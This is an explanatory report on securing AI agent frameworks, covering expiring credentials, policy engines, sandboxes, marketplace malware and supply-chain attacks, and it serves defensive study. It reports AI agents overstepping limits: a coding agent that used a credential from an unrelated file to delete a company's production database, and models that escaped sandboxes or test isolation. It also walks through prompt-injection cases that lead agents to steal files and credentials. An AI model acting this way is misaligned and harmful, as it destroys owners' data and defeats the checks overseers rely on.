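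### Credentials that expire

A credential can also be set to expire. GitHub already lets an application obtain tokens that expire after one hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends putting expiry timers on any authority that one agent passes to another and prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges.

Parkinson and colleagues go further and propose "elastic least privilege", in which an agent starts with a small set of permissions and borrows others within limits its owner has set. In their example, the agent can keep read permission for up to 60 minutes and write permission for up to 20. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills slowly, and more powerful permissions use more of it. When the budget runs out, the agent loses all the permissions it borrowed.

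A short simulation covers two cases. In the first, an agent fixing a build borrows permission to read the code and asks for write access only after finding the fault. It holds write access for 6 minutes, compared with 20 if it had asked for everything at the start. In the second, an injected instruction makes the agent collect its user's private code. It borrows read access to eight private repositories before the budget stops it, and keeps each for between 11 and 18 minutes.

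That is plenty of time to copy a repository. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a disclosure can happen in seconds, and that irreversible actions need to be either prohibited outright or approved each time. In their simulation, a separate ban on publishing the private code protected it. Expiry is more useful against a stolen credential that an attacker tries days later, or against permissions that everyone has forgotten. It is also awkward for recurring work. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, an agent that updates a calendar from the inbox every day would have to regain the same permissions each morning.

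Nobody has yet built Parkinson and colleagues' full system, but other researchers have tested its idea of showing the agent how powerful each tool is. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models. In the best case, the information halved unnecessary use of powerful tools, a drop of 19.3 percentage points. But on most models, it mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool until the agent had tried the ordinary ones.

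Training can have a similar effect. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) trained a small model to avoid using more authority than its task required, and the rate of such errors fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. Both papers recommend using these methods in addition to enforcement outside the model.

### Progent: a model writes the rules and code enforces them

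Progent, from Shi and colleagues, has a language model write a new policy for each task. Ordinary code then checks every tool call against it. For the bookkeeper's request to draft the week's payments, the rules might look like this in simplified form:

```
forbid draft_payment   when amount > 5000
allow  search_mailbox  when period = this week
allow  look_up_ledger
allow  draft_payment
```

The company wrote the first line, which applies to every task, and the model cannot override it. The model wrote the other three lines from the bookkeeper's request and the list of tools, before reading any email. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, so the assistant cannot send email or payments. This follows the principle of fail-safe defaults. When Progent blocks a call, it gives the agent the reason, so the agent can try another way to finish the task.

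After a tool returns a result, the model may propose a new policy. Progent accepts it automatically only if every call it allows was already allowed under the current policy. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical constraints can be satisfied, compares the two policies. For example, once the ledger has supplied the week's account numbers, the model could limit drafts to those accounts, and Progent would accept the change. If an invoice tricked the model into proposing a policy that allows email, the solver would detect the addition and Progent would ask for approval.

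The solver can't distinguish a legitimate added permission from a harmful one. A supplier or an attacker could write that the real invoice is on a website. Either message would make the model propose access to a web page, and someone would have to decide whether to allow it. Progent reduces how often this happens, since only 6% of policy updates in the AgentDojo tests added permissions. That matters because people approve most requests. Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, although many of those requests may have been reasonable.

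Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote the policies. It also ran the agent unless the table lists another model. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Test | No defence | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all additions approved automatically | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, first policy never updated | 39.9% | 2.5% |
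| AgentDojo, a person reviews the first policy and every addition | 39.9% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, agent runs on Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| ASB, all additions approved automatically | 70.3% | 3.9% |

Agents completed about as many harmless tasks with Progent as without it. CaMeL usually reduces task completion more, perhaps because it commits the agent to a plan before the agent has read anything, whereas Progent lets the agent change its plan as long as its tool calls stay within the policy.

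The headline figure of 1.0% comes from a run in which Progent approved every addition, to imitate a careless user. The solver's guarantee did not produce that result, because nobody refused anything. Most of the protection came from the first policy, which the model wrote before it could see any hostile text. This suggests that a company could get much of the benefit without updating the policy when a task's needs are clear from the request. The run with human review shows how much protection a careful reviewer can add, but a busy bookkeeper might not do as well.

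Progent checks tool calls, so it cannot stop an attack that only changes what the agent writes to its user. It also permits any harmful action that fits the task, such as choosing an attacker's product from several valid options. A forged invoice for 4,000 from a supplier in the ledger would pass every rule above. On ASB, most of the successful attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones, and Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing which to trust.

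*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that handwritten policies are prone to error and that hostile tool results might lead Progent to loosen a policy. The May 2026 version of Progent addresses the second problem by requiring approval for additions, but an owner who turns on automatic approval loses that protection.

### Grants that can only shrink

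Agents also pass permissions to one another. A coordinating agent that creates a sub-agent has to decide what the sub-agent may do. *From Procedures to Permissions* cites a study in which models often gave sub-agents more access to a workspace than their tasks required.

Zou and colleagues argue that policy engines, the programs that decide whether to permit a request, fail open when misconfigured. They use the term loosely, since the check still takes place. They mean that an over-generous rule permits requests it should refuse, without any sign of trouble, because the system has nothing else to compare the rule with.

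AgentKernel would provide that comparison. The developer of an agent sets the most it may ever do, the company that runs it grants some of this, and AgentKernel narrows the grant further according to the situation. The agent's actual permissions are those on all three lists:

*S*<sub>actual</sub> = *S*<sub>developer</sub> ∩ *S*<sub>company</sub> ∩ *S*<sub>situation</sub>

If the PDF skill's developer lists reading files and opening network connections, and the company mistakenly allows reading files and sending payments, the skill can only read files, because that is the only permission on both lists. Delegation cannot add permissions either. AgentKernel records each agent's maximum permissions in a signed credential and refuses to create a sub-agent whose permissions exceed its parent's. Changing a setting later cannot widen an agent's permissions beyond that maximum, because the setting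 does not alter the credential.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a similar rule and traces it to capabilities, the tokens that Hardy favoured, and to macaroons, credentials whose holders can add restrictions but never remove them. Tallam's software applied the rule correctly in every trial and took a few microseconds per decision, so speed is not an obstacle. But Tallam did not test it with a working agent, and Zou and colleagues argue for AgentKernel without providing measurements.

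The rule would have stopped Costello's test of ServiceNow's agents, in which an agent that could only categorise tickets recruited another that could change records, because the second agent would have had no more authority than the first while acting for it. But the rule would also have prevented legitimate use of the same feature, which exists so that an agent can get help with something it cannot do itself. Under a shrinking rule, a coordinator must hold every permission that any of its helpers will need. If the invoice assistant's four components became four sub-agents, their coordinator would need all three necessary permissions, and anyone who took over the coordinator would have them too.

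Shrinking permissions this way also leaves an unnecessary permission in place if every source grants it. If the developer, the company and the situation all allow sending payments, the intersection does too. The rule protects best against one party's mistake when another has been strict, so it is more useful between organisations than for an owner who sets up everything alone.

### Limits on combinations

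Permissions can be dangerous in combination even when each one is reasonable. Tallam notes that policy engines usually evaluate each request separately, so they may allow an agent to read a confidential file and then send an external message, without checking whether the message contains the file.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the data and send it out. Removing any one of them blocks the attack. Willison blames MCP for encouraging people to mix tools from different makers, since no single maker can see the resulting combination. The GitHub connection in Parkinson and colleagues' example supplied all three capabilities by itself.

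Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule and broadens the last item to include changing anything, not only communicating. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

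An agent that needs all three should act only with approval from a person or some other reliable check. Each of Meta's examples restricts one of the three. A travel assistant that searches the web and has access to its user's private details needs approval before it books anything. A research assistant that browses freely works without the user's data or logged-in accounts. A coding agent that can change a company's live systems reads only material from approved authors.

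The invoice assistant with three grants satisfies the rule. It reads strangers' invoices and the company's ledger, but it can't open outside connections, and its drafts have no effect until the bookkeeper sends them. If the company let the PDF skill open network connections, the assistant would have all three properties. The company could instead let the assistant send payments unsupervised and accept invoices only from senders it already trusts, but then someone would have to process each new supplier's invoice by hand.

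Some useful tasks do not fit Meta's rule. Meta concedes that it suits background tasks badly, because nobody is there to approve actions. Parkinson and colleagues mention a programmer who wants an agent to move private code into a public repository after it has read untrusted text. Removing the agent's access to the private code before it publishes does not help, because the code is still in its prompt. Their design therefore counts every property the agent has had since the session began, and the programmer would need the owner's permission for that one transfer. This is stricter than Meta's rule, which lets an agent browse the web and then open internal systems if it first loses the ability to communicate.

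Noyan tested a related approach, banning combinations of permissions based on the invented company's policy. When the task predictor was not working, the bans removed between 11.5% and 13.6% of the weighted permissions in three departments, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. When the predictor was working, the bans added no measurable protection. They were applied before each task began and covered every permission the task might use. Noyan concludes that such bans need finer permissions and should apply while the agent works, when the system can detect which permissions the agent has combined.

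Willison's trifecta covers only data theft. An agent with no way to communicate could still delete its owner's files. Meta's rule covers that case, but not the agent's own mistakes, excessive permissions or false statements in its answers. Meta presents it as a supplement to least privilege and warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail because someone confirms a warning without reading it. The invoice assistant has this weakness. A supplier's forged bill for a believable amount breaks no limit on individual or combined permissions, so only the bookkeeper can stop the payment.

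## Can isolation contain a compromised part of an agent?

A policy that forbids the PDF skill to open network connections works only if something outside the skill's code enforces it. Otherwise, if the code runs with all of the bookkeeper's permissions, it can connect to any address the computer can reach, and the framework may have no record of it. OpenSSH and Chromium solved this problem by moving their riskiest work into a restricted process, and agent frameworks can use the same kind of isolation.

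Developers can isolate each command, each extension or the whole agent. They can also separate agents from one another, users from one another, and the agent from its credentials. These boundaries rely on different software and fail to stop different attacks, so a framework may need several.

### Around each command

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that coding agents run commands with the same permissions as their users. Claude Code originally dealt with this by asking for approval before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users paid less attention to each request as they received more of them, and this problem appeared within weeks.

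Anthropic then added a sandbox for shell commands. The operating system enforces it, using the built-in Seatbelt on macOS and a program called bubblewrap on Linux, and applies the same limits to any process a command starts. A sandboxed command can change only certain files and can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each requested address against a list.

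A permission rule checks the text of a command before it runs. A sandbox limits what the command can do while it runs, so it still offers protection if someone has misjudged the command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes such a mistake. Claude Code used to run a routine network command without asking, and a researcher showed that an injected instruction could make the agent use that command to send out a programmer's secrets.

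Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. The table, based on Anthropic's documentation, shows what happens when a user turns the sandbox on in the mode where Claude Code asks for approvals.

| Situation | Default with the sandbox on | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| A command writes a file | Allowed in the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added | Block chosen files or folders |
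| A command reads a file | Allowed almost everywhere, including files that hold credentials | Block chosen files, or the user's personal folders outside the project |
| A command contacts a new address | The user decides | Refuse without asking |
| The sandbox blocks a command | Claude may ask to retry it outside the sandbox | Allow no retries |
| The sandbox cannot start | Commands run without it | Claude Code refuses to start |

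The last default fails open, like CrewAI's code tool. If a user turns the sandbox on but lacks a required program or is running Claude Code directly on Windows, commands run without a sandbox. And if the user has already created a rule that allows a command, the same rule lets Claude retry it outside the sandbox without asking.

The default for reading files also weakens a claim Anthropic made when it launched the sandbox. *Beyond permission prompts* said that a compromised Claude Code could not steal the keys a programmer uses to log in to other machines. Under the current default, a command can read those keys unless the user has blocked them, so only the network limit prevents the theft. Anthropic says a sandbox needs both kinds of limit, because without network limits an agent could send out private files, and without file limits it could alter the system to gain network access.

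For a similar reason, the sandbox stops commands from changing the files in the project folder from which Claude Code loads its settings, skills and hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points). Otherwise, a compromised command could give itself more permissions for the next session.

The sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. MCP servers and hooks on the user's machine run outside it with the user's full access. Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files also run outside it and follow separate permission rules. Blocking sandboxed commands from reading a file therefore does not stop Claude from opening it with the built-in tool.

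Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use, because commands could run inside it without approval. That figure does not measure security, and it may not apply to other users, who may work differently from Anthropic's staff. Fewer prompts could improve security if people read the remaining ones more carefully, but Anthropic does not report whether they do.

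### Around the whole agent

A boundary around the entire agent also covers its file tools, MCP servers and hooks. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, a user can build one by running the whole Claude Code process in an operating-system sandbox, a container or a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Anthropic also offers cloud sessions, which run in virtual machines on its servers.

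A container usually shares the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let code escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel and provides stronger separation, but it takes more work to set up. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide from the security firm Sophos, recommends cloud environments where possible because they separate the agent more strongly and need less configuration. It adds that most agent frameworks leave sandboxing off by default. OpenClaw, for example, can run its tools in a separate container for each session if the owner turns this on, but its documentation calls the result "not a perfect security boundary".

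An outer boundary can also help when an attacker deceives the user instead of the model. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic ran an exercise in which an employee received a plausible request for help and pasted the attached prompt into Claude Code. The prompt contained ordinary set-up steps, along with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did both in 24 of 25 runs. Defences that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect, because the user had entered the instructions. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and outgoing connections would reliably stop this kind of attack.

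Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, uses a virtual machine because its users can't be expected to judge shell commands. The machine contains only the folders the user selects. At first the whole agent ran inside it, but any failure during start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside the machine. The code the agent runs stayed inside, where the limits on files and network access still apply. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers outside, partly because some of them had to work with other programs on the user's computer. A malicious MCP server therefore has more access than it would have had originally.

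The virtual machine also keeps out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers. That software can detect that a virtual machine is running, but not what happens inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Around extensions, agents and users

Web browsers and phones also have to run code that their makers did not write. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains that a browser can isolate a page's third-party content and restrict which data a script may read, and that Android discourages apps from loading new code as they run. An agent framework can similarly run a skill's program in its own process or container, with access to one folder and no network.

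However, isolating the program does not affect the skill's written instructions to the model. A plugin is harder to isolate because it runs inside the framework's own process. Claude Code's mods are plugins of this kind, and any process a mod starts runs outside the sandbox.

A framework also has to set up the boundary before it loads anything untrusted. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project run code before the user had agreed to trust it. In one, Claude Code read the project's settings at start-up, and those settings could include a hook, which is a command that Claude Code runs automatically. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before loading the project's settings. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 definition of complete mediation, the principle that a system must check every access,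 already covered start-up.

Developers can isolate agents by giving each one its own container or virtual machine and its own credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that credentials shared by several agents are easier to steal, and that poor separation lets a compromise spread between agents. Claude Code's sub-agents share a process and a sandbox configuration with the agent that created them, so the sandbox protects the computer from all of them but does not protect them from one another.

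Agents on different machines can influence one another if they use the same services. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argues that email, chat and shared documents could carry a hostile instruction from one personal agent to another. If each agent that follows the instruction also passes it on, the instruction spreads like a computer worm. Sandboxing each agent would not stop this, because the agents need to send and receive messages to do their jobs.

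Users who do not trust one another need to be separated. On a shared machine, they can have separate operating-system accounts or, as OpenClaw recommends, separate gateways. Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, runs code in containers on the company's servers and deletes each session's files afterwards. Much of the security work before its launch went into protecting customers from one another.

Separate accounts help less if everyone uses one powerful agent. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's hypothetical cases, a company gives an agent broad access so that it can install security updates. An employee outside the IT department asks it to install an update and also delete the firewall's logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to, even though the employee's would not. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, and it can happen without the agent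 leaving its sandbox.

### Between the agent and its credentials

Code inside a sandbox cannot steal a credential that never enters the sandbox, whether the danger comes from an attacker, a careless user or the model's own mistake.

Claude Code's cloud sessions protect the user's GitHub token by keeping it outside the sandbox, which contains only a temporary credential with limited access. When Claude uploads code, the request goes to a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks the credential and the operation, including whether the code is going to the permitted branch. The proxy then adds the real token and forwards the request to GitHub.

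On a user's own computer, Claude Code can give sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of a real password or key. The proxy substitutes the real value when a command contacts an approved address. Users have to list each credential they want to protect and turn on an experimental feature that lets the proxy decrypt traffic, so many probably go without this protection.

As McKerchar notes, a compromised agent can misuse a service without learning its password. In the simplest arrangements, the agent still writes the whole request, including the address, and a proxy only adds the credential. In a safer design, which McKerchar calls a sealed tool, a separate process holds the credential, accepts a few values in a fixed format, makes the request itself and returns only the result. The agent cannot change the address or invent a new kind of request. However, someone has to define every operation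 in advance, and McKerchar found no single project that provided the complete design.

### Why a sandbox cannot recognise an improper payment

An operating system controls files, processes and network connections, so it can't distinguish a payment to a supplier from a payment to a thief. Both are encrypted messages to the bank's address. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the term "semantic gap" for this mismatch between a policy about payments and a sandbox that enforces limits on files and addresses. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, gives the example of a gym agent that had limits on which service it could call, but not on whose reservations it could act on.

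Claude Cowork's network proxy allowed connections to Anthropic's servers because Cowork needs them to work. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on those servers. The proxy let the upload through because the address was allowed. Anthropic fixed this by rejecting requests that do not carry the session's own token, and concluded that allowing an address means allowing every function available there.

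A check can be more precise where the meaning of an action is visible. The GitHub proxy can refuse an upload to the wrong branch because its developers wrote it to interpret GitHub's operations. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox for agents that use web browsers. It checks the requests that the browser sends to websites rather than mouse clicks, because the same click can do different things on different pages. It relies on the websites' developers to explain what those requests do. This kind of check requires separate work for each service, whereas one operating-system sandbox can contain almost any program.

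The table applies each boundary to the invoice assistant.

| Boundary | How the company could use it | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Each command | Let the PDF program read one attachment, without network access | False text in the program's output |
| Whole agent | Run the assistant in a virtual machine that contains only the invoice folder | Misuse of the mailbox, ledger or bank connection |
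| Each extension | Run the PDF skill's code in its own process, without credentials | The skill's written instructions to the model |
| Between agents | Put the payroll agent on another gateway and machine | A hostile instruction in an email from one agent to the other |
| Between users | Give each employee a separate assistant and memory | A dishonest request from an employee with the right permissions |
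| Credentials | Keep the bank credential in a service that can only draft payments | A draft with the wrong supplier or amount |

If the PDF skill were malicious, these boundaries would keep its code away from the company's letters and bank credential. They would not stop a believable forged invoice, because the assistant would process it entirely through permitted connections.

### Can a boundary hold a capable model?

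Every isolation boundary depends on software, and a sufficiently capable model may find a flaw in it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models in the company's internal cybersecurity tests got past their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Test runs that were supposed to be separate shared a service, and no outside attacker was directing the models.

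Virtual machines may not be strong enough either. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester who found that an ordinary virtual machine could not contain GPT-5.6-Cyber. The tester blamed the amount of software the agent could attack, and said that even giving the machine a display adds more. This supports the principle of economy of mechanism, since a stripped-down machine gives the agent less software to attack.

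Anthropic's experience was more encouraging. Its virtual machines and other widely used isolation software proved dependable, and the part that failed was a proxy that Anthropic had written. But the model sent data through a connection that the boundary allowed, so it did not have to break out of the virtual machine. The tester's result is better evidence about a model skilled at attacking software. Anthropic also reports that its models have sometimes escaped a sandbox to complete an ordinary task, so an agent may test its boundary even when nobody has told it to.

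*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the OpenAI incident to incomplete use of security principles, not to a limit of isolation itself. The controls lacked complete mediation because they did not check every indirect route through the shared service. They also let information pass between runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart, and gave the models broader access than their work required. On this view, developers should extend the isolation boundary to cover shared services and indirect routes.

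The paper also argues that explicit policies have advantages over relying on a model's good behaviour. People can understand why a policy refused an action, and they can check the policy and the code that enforces it against a specification. They can also remove permissions from a policy without allowing anything it already blocks, whereas retraining a model to refuse one kind of request might change how it responds to another.

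This last advantage depends on the enforcement code working correctly, and the objection is that it may not. The paper treats the model as a possible attacker of that code and requires every part the model can reach to withstand attack. It acknowledges that such boundaries are hard to build and test, particularly when they depend on large, general-purpose services.

The reply therefore explains why one boundary failed but does not prove that a complete one is possible. After almost any escape, investigators could find a route that nobody had checked and say the principles had not been fully applied. A boundary that capable models repeatedly attacked without success would be stronger evidence, but not proof, because testing cannot show that no flaws remain, as the Air Force panel observed in 1972. As well as building more isolated sandboxes and restricting internet access, OpenAI is monitoring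 its models' reasoning more closely and setting stricter requirements for their behaviour.

The objection is weaker for the invoice assistant's PDF skill. Its author has to write the code in advance and, without a network connection, can't send it new instructions if its first attempt to escape fails. A capable model can study the sandbox's boundary while working and keep trying different approaches, so a sandbox that reliably contains the skill may not contain the model that uses it.

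## Which single failures defeat the whole system, and do extra layers help?

How much harm a program can do after escaping its sandbox depends on what it can access outside. The invoice company depends on a single credential, and an agent framework can depend just as heavily on its gateway, the marketplace that supplies its skills, or one of its libraries. It may also rely on the model to limit its own actions, or on a person to approve them.

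The usual remedy is a second safeguard, but this helps only if it stops attacks that the first one misses.

### The gateway

In OpenClaw and similar frameworks, the gateway loads skills and plugins, keeps the agent's memory and settings, and runs its tools. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an attacker gets inside the gateway. The researchers placed marked credentials in the agent's workspace, ran 406 attack tasks, and checked whether the marks turned up in places such as outgoing messages, saved memories or the gateway's log. They tested five language models and three frameworks, OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw. SeClaw is a slimmed-down version of OpenClaw with extra defences.

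Malicious plugins succeeded every time on frameworks without hardening, whichever model the agent used, because a plugin does not have to persuade the model to do anything. SeClaw addressed this partly by no longer letting skills bundle plugins, which applies the principle of economy of mechanism. The researchers attacked copies of the real software in containers, so their result shows what a malicious plugin could do but doesn't measure how often owners install one.

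The gateway often controls the credentials too. Niu and colleagues note that these frameworks use one shared set of credentials for outgoing calls, regardless of which source prompted them.

### The marketplace

ClawHub is the main marketplace for OpenClaw skills. In early 2026, according to Li and colleagues, anyone with an account more than a week old could publish there by uploading a single instruction file. The security firm Koi audited ClawHub in *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) and found that 341 of 2,857 skills, about 12%, were malicious. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, and the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills.

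Many of these skills belonged to one campaign. The attackers imitated the names of popular skills and inflated their own download counts. Their skills collected passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets from the machines of people who installed them. Another security team, cited by Li and colleagues, had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February, 677 of them to a single account. That is more than Koi reported eleven days later, so the two teams must have counted differently. On either count, a few publishers could reach everyone who trusted the marketplace.

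OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal, a service that combines dozens of antivirus engines, scan every skill. A language model also reviews each package. Based on that review, ClawHub automatically approves skills classified as benign, blocks those classified as malicious, and rescans every skill daily. OpenClaw warned that this was "not a silver bullet", because a skill can use ordinary language, which matches no known virus, to direct an agent to do harm.

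Later studies support that warning, although the marketplace seems to have improved. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) examined 66,157 ClawHub skills collected on 20 April and confirmed 627 as malicious, slightly under 1%. That is much lower than Koi's 12%, but the methods differ, so scanning may not account for all of the fall. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable in the marketplace, all with warning labels. Removing a malicious skill protects later users but does not recover what the skill has already stolen.

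*MalSkills* (2026) found 262 previously unreported malicious skills in three marketplaces that already screened uploads, including ClawHub. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found five more that ClawHub had failed to block between February and May, which OpenClaw deleted after Unit 42 reported them. Two of the five made agents act for their publishers' financial gain, and a scanner designed to find viruses may not recognise this as an attack.

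### A shared library

Some agent frameworks use LiteLLM, an open-source library that passes requests to models from different companies. Developers and automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python packages. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions with code that, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to an outside server. People who hadn't chosen LiteLLM could also be affected, because an agent framework or MCP server might install it for them.

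PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions. One machine can download a package many times, so the number of victims may be much smaller. LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes, whereas PyPI says 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's timeline seems more reliable because it is more detailed, and it puts the first user report 79 minutes after the upload.

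Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner LiteLLM used to check its own code. LiteLLM had not fixed which version of Trivy to use, and its build system picked up a compromised one. Every step of the build shared one environment, which also contained long-lived passwords for publishing new releases. The scanner did not need those passwords, but it could read them, and the attackers used them to publish their own versions of LiteLLM.

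If LiteLLM had run the Trivy scanner in a separate environment, the compromised scanner would have had no release passwords to steal. Dholakia and Jaff have since begun separating testing, scanning and publishing, and replacing the permanent passwords with credentials that expire quickly. These changes apply compartmentalisation and least privilege to the system that builds the library.

Users could also have protected themselves. LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected because it fixes the version of each package it contains. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetch the newest version automatically, and it recommends setting the installer to ignore any release less than, say, three days old, which would have been long enough in this case. But this delay holds back urgent security fixes unless someone makes an exception, and it relies on other people to find the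 problem in the meantime.

### One credential and the backups

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking management software for car rental firms. No attacker was involved. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane) gives the founder's account. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem. It found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, in nine seconds.

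PocketOS had created that credential to manage web addresses, but it gave access to the whole account. Crane says that Railway offered no credential with narrower access. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that customers could limit a credential to one project or environment, but concedes that this option was not obvious when they created one. Both accounts describe an insecure default, since the easiest way to create a credential gave it far more access than it needed.

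Railway already waited 48 hours before erasing a volume deleted through its website, so that customers could reverse an accidental deletion. The older API that the agent used erased volumes immediately. Complete mediation would have required the same delay on both routes, and Abdelwahab says Railway has now added it to the API.

Crane initially reported that the backups were gone too, because Railway stored them in the same volume as the data. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The recent data had survived. Railway also kept off-site disaster backups, and according to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both companies confirmed the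 recovery. Railway's chief executive said the recovery took 30 minutes once the two founders were in contact.

The backups that customers could see gave little protection against this accident because the command that deleted the volume also removed them from view. The off-site copies helped because they were not deleted with the volume.

### The model as its own guard

PocketOS had also relied on written rules. Crane says Cursor's built-in instructions and the project's own rules both restricted destructive actions. These were not independent safeguards, because both were text in the model's prompt and depended on the model following it.

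When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. The agent wrote this after the event, so it is weak evidence of why it acted. The answer quotes one of the rules, which prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code. Deleting a volume at Railway is not a git command, so the agent had to extend the rule to a case its author had not listed. A credential without permission to delete volumes would have stopped the agent however it interpreted the rule. Attacks expose the same weakness, because when a model is responsible for enforcing its own limits, anyone who deceives the model also gets past those limits.

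### When layers add up

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend several overlapping safeguards so that no single failure compromises the whole system. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much protection a second safeguard can add.

Suppose 1,000 attacks have to get past two safeguards, each of which misses 10% of attacks when used alone. The first stops 900 and lets 100 through. The result then depends on how well the second performs against those particular 100:

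*P*(both miss) = *P*(first misses) × *P*(second misses, given that the first has missed)

Suppose a system faces 1,000 attacks and its first safeguard misses 100 of them. If a second safeguard fails independently and also misses 10%, it lets through 10 of those 100, or 1% of all attacks. If the same attacks defeat both safeguards, all 100 get through and the second adds nothing. If half of the first safeguard's misses always get past the second, and the second misses 10% of the other half, then 50 + 5 = 55 attacks get through, or 5.5%.

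Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| How the two safeguards' misses overlap | Attacks that get past both | Chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 63% |
| Half of the first one's misses always pass the second | 5.5% | 99.7% |
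| The same attacks pass both | 10% | More than 99.9% |

An outsider can easily send the invoice assistant 100 malicious emails. If two independent safeguards each miss 10% of such emails, the chance that at least one gets past both is 63%. A third independent safeguard with the same miss rate would reduce that chance to about 10%. Limiting the attacker to ten attempts would have nearly the same effect, if the company could recognise the attacker behind different addresses.

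Real attempts are rarely independent. If a filter always makes the same decision on the same message, sending that message 100 times achieves no more than sending it once. But an attacker who learns from each refusal may have a better than 63% chance of success.

The calculation also assumes that an attack has to defeat every safeguard. When the failure of any one component can defeat the whole system, adding components increases the risk. If a framework depends on five components and each has an independent 1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 5%. LiteLLM's scanner was meant to reduce risk, but giving it access to the release passwords created another way for the whole system to fail.

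### Which safeguards fail together?

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about overlap, comparing three of ClawHub's scanners on 67,453 skills. VirusTotal looks mainly for known malware, a second scanner searches for risky patterns in code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector analyses a skill's instructions and the capabilities it declares. The researchers work for NVIDIA and the OpenClaw Foundation, so they were studying their own organisations' products.

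The scanners rarely flagged the same skills because they examine different things. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one, and no two scanners shared more than 10.4% of their combined warnings. ClawHub's final automated review classified 206 skills as malicious, of which VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. The review classified 25,504 skills as suspicious, and SkillSpector had flagged about three quarters of them.

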